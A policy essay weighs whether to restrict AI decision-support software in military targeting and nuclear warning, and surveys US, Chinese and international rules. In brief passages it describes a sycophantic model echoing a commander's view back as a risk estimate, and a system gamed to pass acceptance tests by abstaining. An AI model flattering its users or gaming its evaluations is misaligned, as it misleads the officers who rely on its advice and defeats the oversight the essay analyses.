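A statement by China's defence ministry in March 2026, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("human primacy in military AI"), comes closer to the proposed restriction. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", which he said erodes ethical restraints and accountability. His objection covers AI that influences decisions as well as AI that makes them by itself. But he did not say how much influence was excessive, and he was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, which gave him a motive to criticise a rival.

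Chinese academic writing deals more with risk than with responsibility. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles, most of them by authors with ties to the military or the defence industry. Most of these authors feared that faster operations, delegated decisions and systems nobody can explain would let a crisis get out of control, and some thought it could become nuclear. Bresnick adds that the articles are not official guidance.

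Other Chinese authors are less worried. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a study of how AI changes war, Jia and Wang (2020) concluded that the technology would strengthen great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability. Zhang's (2024) article in a Chinese navy newspaper, *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, told readers to reject both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do everything.

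The systems the Chinese military buys may also differ from those defended in its newspaper. Lim cites an analysis of thousands of the military's procurement requests, which concluded that China's leaders may want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support for this idea in the newspaper.

*Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, a Western article named after the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, goes further than any of these Chinese texts. It argues that AI cannot reliably or safely complement people in the judgements that inform command, let alone replace them. That would rule out much of the advice these systems give, even if a human always made the decision. Huitt (2025), a US Army lieutenant colonel, argues in *Leadership* that AI cannot replace the human factor in leaders' decisions,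 a more common view that is compatible with using the software in every headquarters.

### Maps and radar bear no responsibility either

Armies have always relied on tools that cannot be held accountable. An inaccurate map can cause artillery to shell a village, yet nobody proposes banning maps. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes the related argument that much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced, because long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons had already distanced the people who use force from those it harms, and AI accelerates this trend.

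The comparison with artillery overlooks that a ranked list affects which village a gunner thinks the enemy is in, whereas a longer-range gun affects only where he stands.

Maps are a better comparison because, like these systems, they shape what a commander believes. But a map does not recommend anything, and officers can check it against the ground or another map. Jia and Wang describe AI as essentially a tool that processes data by explicit rules, which would put it in the same category as maps. Matthias pointed out, however, that nobody can look up what a neural network has learned.

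This reply explains why software needs more care than a map, but it also gives up part of the first premise. It no longer matters that the instrument cannot bear responsibility, since maps cannot either. What matters is whether a person can judge the instrument's output well enough to answer for relying on it. Supporters of restriction would do better to start from a revised premise:

- For anything that shapes a decision to use force, some person must be able to assess its output and answer for relying on it.

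A good map almost always passes this test, but a targeting system may pass it on a quiet day and fail it on the first night of a war.

### The system may make fewer mistakes than people do

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They had been in a firefight for 20 hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

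The wrong people were shot even though a person had fully met the responsibility condition. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. If a system would prevent such mistakes, a rule that keeps it out of headquarters also harms people, though nobody will be able to identify them.

The best argument for using the software is that it could reduce mistakes. To test this, an army must compare the mistakes people make with the system and without it. The system's own error rate is not enough, because people may catch its mistakes or add new ones. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists fabricated outputs and misclassification among the weaknesses that AI adds to those people already have, such as stress, uncertainty and pressure from the organisation.

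A system that lowers the error rate can still increase the number of mistaken strikes if officers order more strikes with it. Suppose that officers working unaided order 20 strikes a day and choose the wrong building in 10% of them, or two a day. With a new system, the error rate falls to 5%, but the officers order 100 strikes a day, of which five are wrong. If they would have ordered the same 100 strikes over five days without the system, they would have made ten mistakes, so the system has prevented five. If they would have stopped at 20 because they had run out of targets worth attacking, the system has added three. An accuracy test before the war cannot show which of these will happen.

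Mistakes by software can also be harder to notice. In September 2026, CNN reported that during the war with Iran the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. It was relying on an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error, and one source thought the incident had almost started a war. Asked about the case in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, said there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. It is unclear how the analyst used the AI, so we can't tell how much of the error came from the software.

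The philosopher Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn of the West Point study) proposes a standard that accounts for both kinds of error. In a paper in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), he rejects a complete ban on autonomous weapons in favour of what he calls restrictionism. Under this view, an army may use such a weapon in a just war if the weapon behaves as a responsible combatant would. It must take only militarily necessary actions, distinguish combatants from others, never target civilians, and minimise incidental harm. Kahn leaves open whether any machine can do this. His standard would suit decision support if armies applied it to the staff and the software together, and it would sometimes count against staff who worked without software.

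### A team can divide the work

The members of a headquarters divide the work. The weaponeer estimates the blast, the lawyer interprets the law, and the commander takes responsibility. On this view, it is a mistake to demand that a program both estimate risk and take responsibility, because a person can take the responsibility.

The objection defeats the original first premise, because a meteorologist can answer for a cancelled flight even though the meteorologist's computer cannot. But the objection is compatible with the revised premise, as long as the person who takes responsibility can understand the estimate.

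Large systems can make it difficult to question individual analyses, because they merge jobs that different people used to do. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by Arthur Holland Michel, warns that when one system combines several analyses into a single output, the user may be left to judge only whether to rely on the system. In a human staff, the lawyer might have queried the weaponeer's figure before the commander saw it, but a merged system may have nobody in a position to do that.

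Dividing the work also requires team members to be independent of one another. If a commander asks a sycophantic model whether a strike is safe, it may restate his own opinion as a percentage, and he would then be taking responsibility for an estimate that he had partly produced himself.

### A machine that met both conditions might be worse

If engineers built a system that could answer for its advice and assess risk better than any general, the original argument for restricting these systems would give no reason to keep it out of command. Yet many people would find such a system more troubling than today's software, because officers would have little reason to overrule it and after a few years would lose most of their ability to do so.

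A Chinese research team has built an early, crude AI commander. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the system has supreme command in large computer war games and imitates the experience, personality and flaws of human commanders. The researchers keep it inside a laboratory at a military college because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. That prohibition would become more important if the system's judgement improved.

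Supporters of restriction can answer that meeting the two conditions removes one reason for excluding a system but does not entitle it to command. A retired general from a neutral country might be brilliant, honest and willing to stand trial for his mistakes, but no government would put him in charge of its army without asking who appointed him and who could dismiss him. These questions of political authority also apply to a machine, and neither condition covers them.

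This answer works, but it shows that the proposal is incomplete. If a government adopted only the two conditions, its rule would stop applying once the technology improved.

### A state that abstains may lose

The argument against restriction that governments act on is competition. Elsa Kania reported for Brookings (2020) that the major militaries were unwilling to accept any serious constraints on AI weapons, because the weapons might offer an operational advantage. Annett and Giordano (2026) report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, has since said his department had historically used too little AI. Chinese authors reason similarly. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found that defence scholars saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and that many feared China was still behind.

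Each side would rather both hold back than both rush, but neither wants to hold back alone. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, says that militaries with more advanced AI already have clear advantages. If that is right, a country that restricts its own software could lose a war as a result, and the restriction would then protect nobody, including the civilians it was meant to protect.

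One of several replies comes from Summers (2026), who argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the Western alliance has drawn its strength for eighty years from moral legitimacy and the credibility that comes with it. A strike on a school reduces both. This loss is real, but a government that thinks it is about to lose a war will probably accept it.

A better reply is that speed helps only when the information is right. The analyst's false report on the Chinese ship brought two nuclear powers closer to fighting, and an accurate report a day later would have been far more useful to the United States. Lim raises a similar doubt about China, where officers who have watched their superiors disappear in purges have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Any system that learns from their reports will learn the exaggerations too, so a lead in military AI may be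 less useful than it looks from outside.

Rival states also share some dangers. Yuan notes that Chinese analysts worry about shorter decision times and about neither side being able to predict the basis of the other's AI decisions. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, thinks escalation will become more likely if China moves to AI-enabled command, because it will be hard to understand how its military reaches decisions. In such cases, a state that uses the software first may gain nothing, because its rival will be more frightened.

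The competition argument is therefore strong for some tasks, such as defending a ship under missile attack, and weak for others, such as striking a building that has been on a target list for ten years.

### Four ways to draw the line

A policy that restricts only some uses has to specify which ones. Kahn observes that opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to agree on a property that all such weapons share, that nothing else has, and that always violates human dignity. A rule for decision-support software faces the same difficulty, because such software ranges from spreadsheets to nuclear warning systems.

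Three kinds of program illustrate the difficulty: one that forecasts which units will run short of ammunition and proposes supply convoys, one that ranks targets, and one that uses nuclear warning data to estimate how likely it is that an apparent missile launch is real. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists tasks much like all three among those people have proposed for military AI.

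#### By function

A rule could allow systems that describe and restrict those that predict or recommend. The ICRC asks for particular caution with recommendations and predictions. Probasco and colleagues want extra scrutiny of predictions unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data. That exception would cover a program that calculates where a ballistic missile will land, but not one that forecasts an uprising, since even the weather, which people have long measured, can be reliably predicted only about a week ahead.

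The rule sensibly counts a ranked list as a recommendation. But it also covers supply-planning systems, which make predictions and recommendations mostly about moving supplies. It may not cover a nuclear warning system that reports "this is a missile", because that is a description. Suppliers could also avoid the rule by deleting the word "recommended" and leaving the list in the same order.

#### By level of command

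A rule could instead bar senior commanders, whose decisions have the widest effects, from using the software, but allow it at lower levels. Such a rule would be easy to write and explain. However, it would ban supply-planning software at a theatre headquarters, where it is most useful, and allow software that produces target lists in a brigade, where officers have less time and fewer lawyers. The ICRC notes that armies are already moving these systems down the chain of command.

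Reversing the rule does not help with nuclear warning. A head of state makes the final decision, but the first assessment may come from a duty officer like Petrov. A rule based only on who decides would not cover that first assessment, where the mistake enters.

#### By severity and reversibility

The three cases can be ranked by how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. A commander can usually turn a misrouted convoy around, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong house, and a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people within hours.

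There are exceptions even here, since supply-planning software that sends the last ammunition to the wrong valley may get a besieged company killed. A more serious problem is that a rule based on severity alone would restrict tools that prevent harm. Software that flags a school near a target, or that could have noticed the contradiction in Ramos's reports, also shapes a decision to kill. The rule therefore has to consider which mistake the software might cause. A program that can only delay or stop a planned strike should face less strict requirements than one that can start it.

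That distinction is less helpful for nuclear warning, where both mistakes are terrible. A program that dismissed a real attack could leave a country unable to respond. Fear of that outcome could lead a government to put its forces on a more dangerous footing in advance.

#### By whether a human can check the output in time

The fourth test follows from the revised premise. It allows a system's output to influence a decision only if a person can check the output against something other than the system before the decision has to be made.

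The supply planner usually passes, because an officer can check with the depot by phone. If the depot's own figures are false, the call won't help, and someone may have to count the crates in person. Lim thinks this kind of software is more exposed to false reporting than targeting systems that rely on sensors.

For the target list, the test sets a daily limit on names. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, an analyst can do 16 in an eight-hour shift, and ten analysts can do 160. With ten analysts, a list of 160 names a day is acceptable but a list of 1,000 is not, even if the same program produced both. An army that wanted to strike 1,000 new targets a day would need about 63 analysts, which is not many for a large military. This suggests that short reviews are often a staffing choice. The calculation assumes that the analysts have independent information and the authority to reject a target.

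Nuclear warning is the hardest case for this test. A separate radar may confirm or contradict the satellites, but perhaps only after the time for a decision has passed. Under the test, the program's estimate should then have no influence. The officer on duty would still have to judge from the same sensors under the same pressure, and might do worse without the program. The test is also too strict for a ship's missile defence, where nobody can check anything and the software may be the crew's only chance.

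| Line | Supply planner | Ranked target list | Nuclear warning assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Restricts it needlessly | Restricts it, unless the supplier relabels it | May miss it |
| Level of command | Restricts it where it is most useful | Allows it where review is weakest | Depends on whose screen shows it |
| Severity and reversibility | Allows it, with rare exceptions | Restricts it | Restricts it most |
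| Human check in time | Allows it if the stock figures are honest | Allows as many entries as staff can check | Restricts it unless a second sensor reports in time |

Restrictions work best when they take into account both severity, which can determine how thorough the check must be, and the time and staff available, which can determine how much output the system may produce. Level of command adds very little, but a system's function is still a useful warning sign because recommendations are usually harder to check than descriptions.

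### Restriction as a precaution

Supporters of restriction can argue more strongly from what armies do not know about these systems than from the claim that machines cannot be blamed. Armies often do not know how many civilians their strikes kill, so they cannot know how often their software is wrong. If every headquarters uses the same model, a single fault appears in all of them at once, whereas even tired officers make different mistakes from one another. Officers who stop practising a skill may not be able to take over when they discover a fault. It is therefore reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to field the system, as governments do with new medicines, and to make that burden heaviest where the harm is irreversible.

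This case for restriction does not depend on any theory of consciousness, and it would not restrict the supply planner. Its weakness is that officers working without software have never had to prove their error rate either. A regulator who requires that proof only of the software will sometimes reject it even when it makes fewer errors than the officers.

### Wide use with safeguards

Probasco and colleagues open with Croesus, an ancient king who asked an oracle whether he should attack Persia. The oracle said that he would destroy a great empire, and he attacked and destroyed his own. They want commanders to ask what a system was built for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how people understand its output. They do not conclude that commanders should stop asking for advice.

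These questions distinguish good uses from bad ones more precisely than a ban could. A program that works out what a sniper can see from a given hill has a clear purpose, and engineers can test it. An all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends orders to drones lacks a clear purpose, and its users will be tempted to rely on it for untested tasks. Probasco and colleagues also warn that some uncertainty never goes away. An enemy's next move remains a guess, just as the next coin flip does however many flips came before it.

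The best argument for using these systems widely is that software can improve after a failure faster than an army can. According to Keating, Palantir changed its system after the strike on the school in Minab so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. One update can reach every user, while retraining thousands of officers takes years, and its effects fade.

Some advocates argue instead that the integration of AI into armed forces is inevitable. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) take this view in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* but insist on strong governance. Integration is probably inevitable in general, but that proves little about any particular use. Armies will certainly use AI for something and can still keep it away from nuclear warning. Strong governance depends on people respecting safeguards when they are in a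 hurry. Before the Minab strike, officials reportedly ignored alerts that served as a safeguard.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC bases its argument on the law rather than on what machines can do. It argues that because the law places duties on people, people must make the legal judgements, and software may only inform them. Commanders must also assess the information available from all sources, so a commander who relied on a single system's output to decide that a building was a military objective would probably fail to meet that duty.

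The ICRC derives two practical requirements from this. Users must be able to understand and challenge the system's output, which includes knowing its assumptions and comparing the output with another source. They must also have enough time to deliberate. The ICRC points out that soldiers already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. It applies the same reasoning to leaders at the highest level, whose response to a machine's analysis may determine whether a war starts.

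The ICRC holds that legal and ethical duties belong to human beings however powerful the software becomes, so even a machine that met both conditions would not inherit them. This position also avoids the problem with maps, because it never required instruments to bear responsibility. Some philosophers will ask why the duties must belong to humans if something else could one day carry them out better. The ICRC can reply that existing law addresses people and that states have not agreed to change it.

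It is less clear how much a program can shape a decision before the judgement is no longer human. An officer who sees only the buildings that a program has selected still makes the legal determination about each one, and the ICRC asks for "sufficient" scrutiny without saying how much that is. Its requirements may nevertheless be stricter than they sound. Holland Michel's analysis suggests that as systems become more complex, users may be willing to engage with the output but unable to. An army that followed the ICRC's requirements literally would have to stop using, in decisions about attacks, any system whose output its users could not scrutinise, even if the system had performed well in every test.

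## What existing and proposed rules require

The law of armed conflict binds officers who act on a program's advice. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whatever tools they use. It sets no standard for the tools. Few rules do, and most of those were written with weapons in mind, so it is often unclear whether they apply to software that only gives advice.

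### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty binds only states that joined the treaty. The United States and Israel did not, although the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy. The treaty does not specify how to carry out a review, and no state has to publish the result.

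A program like Maven is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the dispute is about whether it counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare. Those who would exempt advisory software from review can cite a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems or platforms used for attack. They can argue that a ranked list does not itself injure anyone. They can also argue that a method of warfare is usually a way of fighting, such as a siege, while ranking buildings is part of how a staff thinks. On this view, if everything that informs a commander needed a review, lawyers would also have to review maps and weather forecasts.

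The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2022 that states should review decision-support systems too. A program that nominates targets may have far more influence on who dies than a new bomb fuse, which does need a review. Some national definitions of a weapon are also broader than the manual's. Australia's 2005 instruction on weapons reviews counted "targeting devices" as weapons. When Maven sends fire orders directly to artillery, the software and the guns arguably form one weapon system.

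There is a good case for reviewing software that selects people or buildings to attack, but a weak one for reviewing maps or software that plans supply convoys.

A review might still achieve little if lawyers assessed the program as they would a bomb. They would ask, for instance, whether an army can direct it at a specific military objective, and a list of targets cannot fail that test by itself. Whether using the program is lawful depends on how old the data are and whether anyone has time to verify an entry. A useful review would therefore examine the software together with its users and set conditions on its use. It might approve the program for fixed sites that a drone has recently observed, but not for names that an analyst checks in 20 seconds. Lawyers would also have to repeat the review after major updates, because their approval would cover only the version they examined.

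### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, and Congress was still using that version as its reference point in the summer of 2026. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 American government paper explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. Human judgement in this sense covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

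The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover Maven, which carries no munitions, but it may cover a guided missile fired at a target from Maven's list as a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that attacks only targets a human operator has selected. The directive does not specify how the operator must select them, so approving the first entry on a list after a glance counts as selecting a target, just as choosing one after a morning of comparing photographs does.

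The procedure is stricter for autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development and again before the military fields it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

These requirements bind the Pentagon's own staff, but the secretary of defense can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress and only has to notify the defense committees of a change within 30 days.

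Other American rules do cover decision support. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to all kinds of AI and state that personnel remain responsible for its development, deployment and use. The principles are so broad that an officer could comply with them in many ways. The defence act for fiscal 2026 is more concrete. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it already uses. This requirement is legally binding and applies whether or not a model is part of a weapon.

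### The Senate committee's text of June 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year, which sets policy for the Pentagon as well as authorising its spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main rules on autonomous weapons and military AI:

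- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase.
- Designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- The Pentagon must set up a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
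- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

#### Which systems it covers

The committee's bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covers more than Directive 3000.09. It has one section on policy for "autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities acquisition" and another on human oversight of the use of force. The committee took much of the bill's language from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial portions from another by Senator Mark Kelly.

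Kelly's bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate as the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, places a general duty on the secretary of defense that covers any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates. That would include decision-support systems such as Maven. But several of the detailed requirements only make sense for weapons. For example, an operator must be able to terminate "the use of force by the weapon system", but a program that ranks buildings uses no force. Certification before fielding applies only to weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision.

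Other requirements suit advisory software well. Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon regularly test whether operators can still identify targets manually, which addresses the kind of skill loss that doctors showed after working with AI. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. The incident repository would record cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. For example, the Pentagon would learn about the error if software nominated a clinic and an analyst removed it before an attack.

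The committee's bill would also require an assessment of how AI affects the skills of military personnel, and another section concerns sourcing for AI outputs.

#### What "ultimate human responsibility" means

Kelly's bill defines the phrase as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the context in which the system operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. These are mostly the conditions of control and knowledge that philosophers require for blame. The definition does not specify who must answer to whom after an unlawful attack, or what consequences that person faces.

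Kelly's bill also has broad exceptions. The power to intervene applies "when appropriate given system design", and the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A contractor could therefore build a system too fast for anyone to supervise and then argue that supervision was not appropriate to its design. Some flexibility is necessary, because a ship's crew cannot review each incoming missile, but a separate clause already protects defensive systems of that kind.

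#### The nuclear rule

The ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest limit in the committee's text, but it is narrow. It covers the decision to initiate a launch, but not the warnings, estimates or lists of options that lead a president to make it. A program could falsely report an attack, as the Soviet satellite system did to Petrov, without breaking the rule. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out of its text.

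#### Rival bills

Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would explicitly cover weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". However, the system must be an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so a targeting program connected to a battery of guns might qualify, but the same program on a planner's laptop probably would not.

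Schiff's bill would also require the Pentagon to identify an accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed, which would prevent the military from blaming the program. But the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system, who might be a general far from the operation. The commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", which nobody can do personally for a thousand strikes a day. The provision would at least establish in advance who has to explain an attack.

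The bill would also require systems to show operators, in real time or close to it, the quality and sufficiency of the data the systems rely on. This less prominent requirement may be more useful. Such a display could have shown how old the entry for the school in Minab was, though officials might have ignored it, as they reportedly ignored the alerts.

The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would for five years require any commander or operator using a covered system to verify every target with a second source not generated exclusively by AI. This is close to the test of whether a person can check the output against something other than the system in time. The bill exempts missile defence, where that test is too strict. But it concerns autonomous weapons, so it leaves out the advisory systems for which a second source would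 be easiest to obtain.

#### What became of the text

The committee's text was not law at the start of December 2026. A motion to take up the bill on the Senate floor was withdrawn on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that only the committee had approved in the Senate. That month, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong rules into the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

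The House Armed Services Committee released the final version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 8 December (Marcia Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). It is a new bill rather than an amended copy of the Senate committee's, so a rule from the June text will take effect only if the negotiators carried it over, both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

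### Declarations and talks between states

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed binding law on AI, regulates many civilian programs that advise on important decisions, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. International texts on military AI cover decision support but are not legally binding.

#### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, and the State Department's description of it expressly mentions decision-support systems. Under the declaration, endorsing states should ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy and use such systems. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing and for training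 that reduces automation bias.

"Appropriate care" is even less definite than "appropriate levels of human judgment". An army could claim to have taken appropriate care after almost any review. But the requirement applies to developers as well as commanders, so it covers the engineer who sets a threshold for flagging vehicles.

The first version contained a stronger commitment on nuclear weapons, which the revised version of November 2023 dropped. States were to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warnings and advice, so humans must be involved in the advice, but software is not excluded from it. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

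#### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 states endorsed. China attended but did not endorse the blueprint, which covers military AI broadly, including decision support, and states that humans remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of the summit documents is binding, and support for them seems to be shrinking as armies use decision-support systems more.

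#### The United Nations

General Assembly resolution 79/239, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to two, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It also asked the secretary-general to collect views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The request put decision support on the UN's agenda, and the Red Cross submission on the subject was one response. A follow-up resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Such resolutions express the assembly's position but do not oblige states to test or withdraw any system.

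Talks on autonomous weapons take place separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts had a mandate to work out elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. An agreement limited to those systems would not apply to a program that recommends a target to an officer, even if the officer always accepted the recommendation. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

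#### Where states could discuss decision support

States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, discuss it as part of military AI in general, or start a separate process for it.

Including decision support in the negotiations on autonomous weapons would make it harder to escape a rule by adding a nominal human approval, since the same negotiators would deal with both kinds of system. But they have spent years disagreeing about what an autonomous weapon is, and decision support is an even broader category. The general discussion of military AI already includes decision support and is open to nearly every state, but its principles are so far too broad to settle how anyone should check a target list. A separate process could focus on targeting and nuclear warning, but it would take up diplomats' time and start another argument about who takes part.

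The general forum seems the most practical place to begin because states there do not first have to agree that an advisory system counts as a weapon. Negotiators could later move a specific rule into a treaty, such as requiring a second source for every target.

### What Washington and Beijing have written down

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, both governments said in their published accounts that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the two leaders. It is a political commitment with no means of verification. Like the Senate committee's rule, it covers the decision but not the advice that precedes it.

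In November 2026, after talks between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had reached a broader agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In China's account, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

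The difference in wording matters because an operator who approves every recommendation is involved without being in control. Without a shared text, each government can adopt whichever meaning suits its existing systems.

### Responsible people and tested systems

The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Covers decision support? | Binding? | Who has the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
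| Article 57 | Yes, when people use it to plan or decide an attack | Yes, for parties | People who plan or decide attacks |
| Article 36 | Disputed | Yes, for parties | The state |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, within the Pentagon | Officials, designers and commanders |
| Senate committee's June text | Yes, judging by its stated scope | Not law by 8 December 2026 | The Pentagon and its personnel |
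| Schiff's bill | Only as part of a weapon system | No | The Pentagon and a designated commander |
| Political Declaration | Yes | No | States and their personnel |
| Resolution 79/239 | Yes | No | States |
| REAIM blueprint | Yes | No | States and the people who use AI |
| US-China statement of 2024 | Not advice, only the nuclear decision | No | The two governments |

None of these rules requires a machine that can bear responsibility, and some texts reject the idea. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted guiding principles stating that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and the REAIM blueprint includes the same principle. The responsibility condition would exclude a program that cannot bear responsibility for its advice, whereas these rules allow the program but require a person who can bear responsibility for using it.

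The rules support the risk condition more, but still only partly. The directive, the Senate committee's text and the Political Declaration all call for testing, which makes people assess the risk of using a system. They do not require the system to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill or to detect when its estimate is poor. Schiff's requirement that a system report the quality of its data comes closest, because the software would have to reveal one reason to doubt its advice.

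A government that adopted the two conditions would therefore create a new kind of rule. The nearest precedent is the proposed ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. That ban would apply regardless of a system's abilities, even if it could explain itself perfectly and estimate every risk correctly.

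## How compliance could be checked and enforced

A limit on machine advice gives inspectors far less to count than the New START treaty did, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and let inspectors pick a missile and count the warheads on it. Two headquarters that run the same targeting program on the same computers may look the same to a visitor, even if analysts in one compare every nomination with new drone footage and analysts in the other approve everything. The software can also be changed in an afternoon, so a program that normally recommends targets may only describe them while inspectors are in the building.

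Using a decision-support system leaves evidence, such as test results, software settings, and records of what people saw and how long they looked at it. The armed forces under the restriction hold nearly all of this evidence, so a state can check much more at its own headquarters than a rival can from abroad.

### Testing a system before accepting it

An acceptance test is a trial that a buyer runs before taking delivery. For a targeting program, the army would use cases whose true answers it knows and the supplier has never seen, and would fix the pass marks beforehand. They might look like this:

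- Of the identifications the program makes at 90% confidence, between 88% and 92% are right.
- Of those it makes at its highest confidence level, fewer than 1% are wrong.
- It abstains on at least 95% of the cases in which cloud or damage makes the image unusable.
- It still answers at least 60% of ordinary cases.

Without the last mark, a supplier could pass by delivering a program that almost never answers.

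These figures are only illustrations. The first mark needs about 1,000 cases, because in a sample of 100 a perfectly calibrated program could easily score 84% or 96%. For the second, the program must get about 300 highest-confidence cases in a row right before the army can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%. The army would need a new set of cases for each condition that matters, such as cities, deserts and smoke, since calibration in clear weather is a poor guide to calibration under cloud. Someone must also have established what was really at each site.

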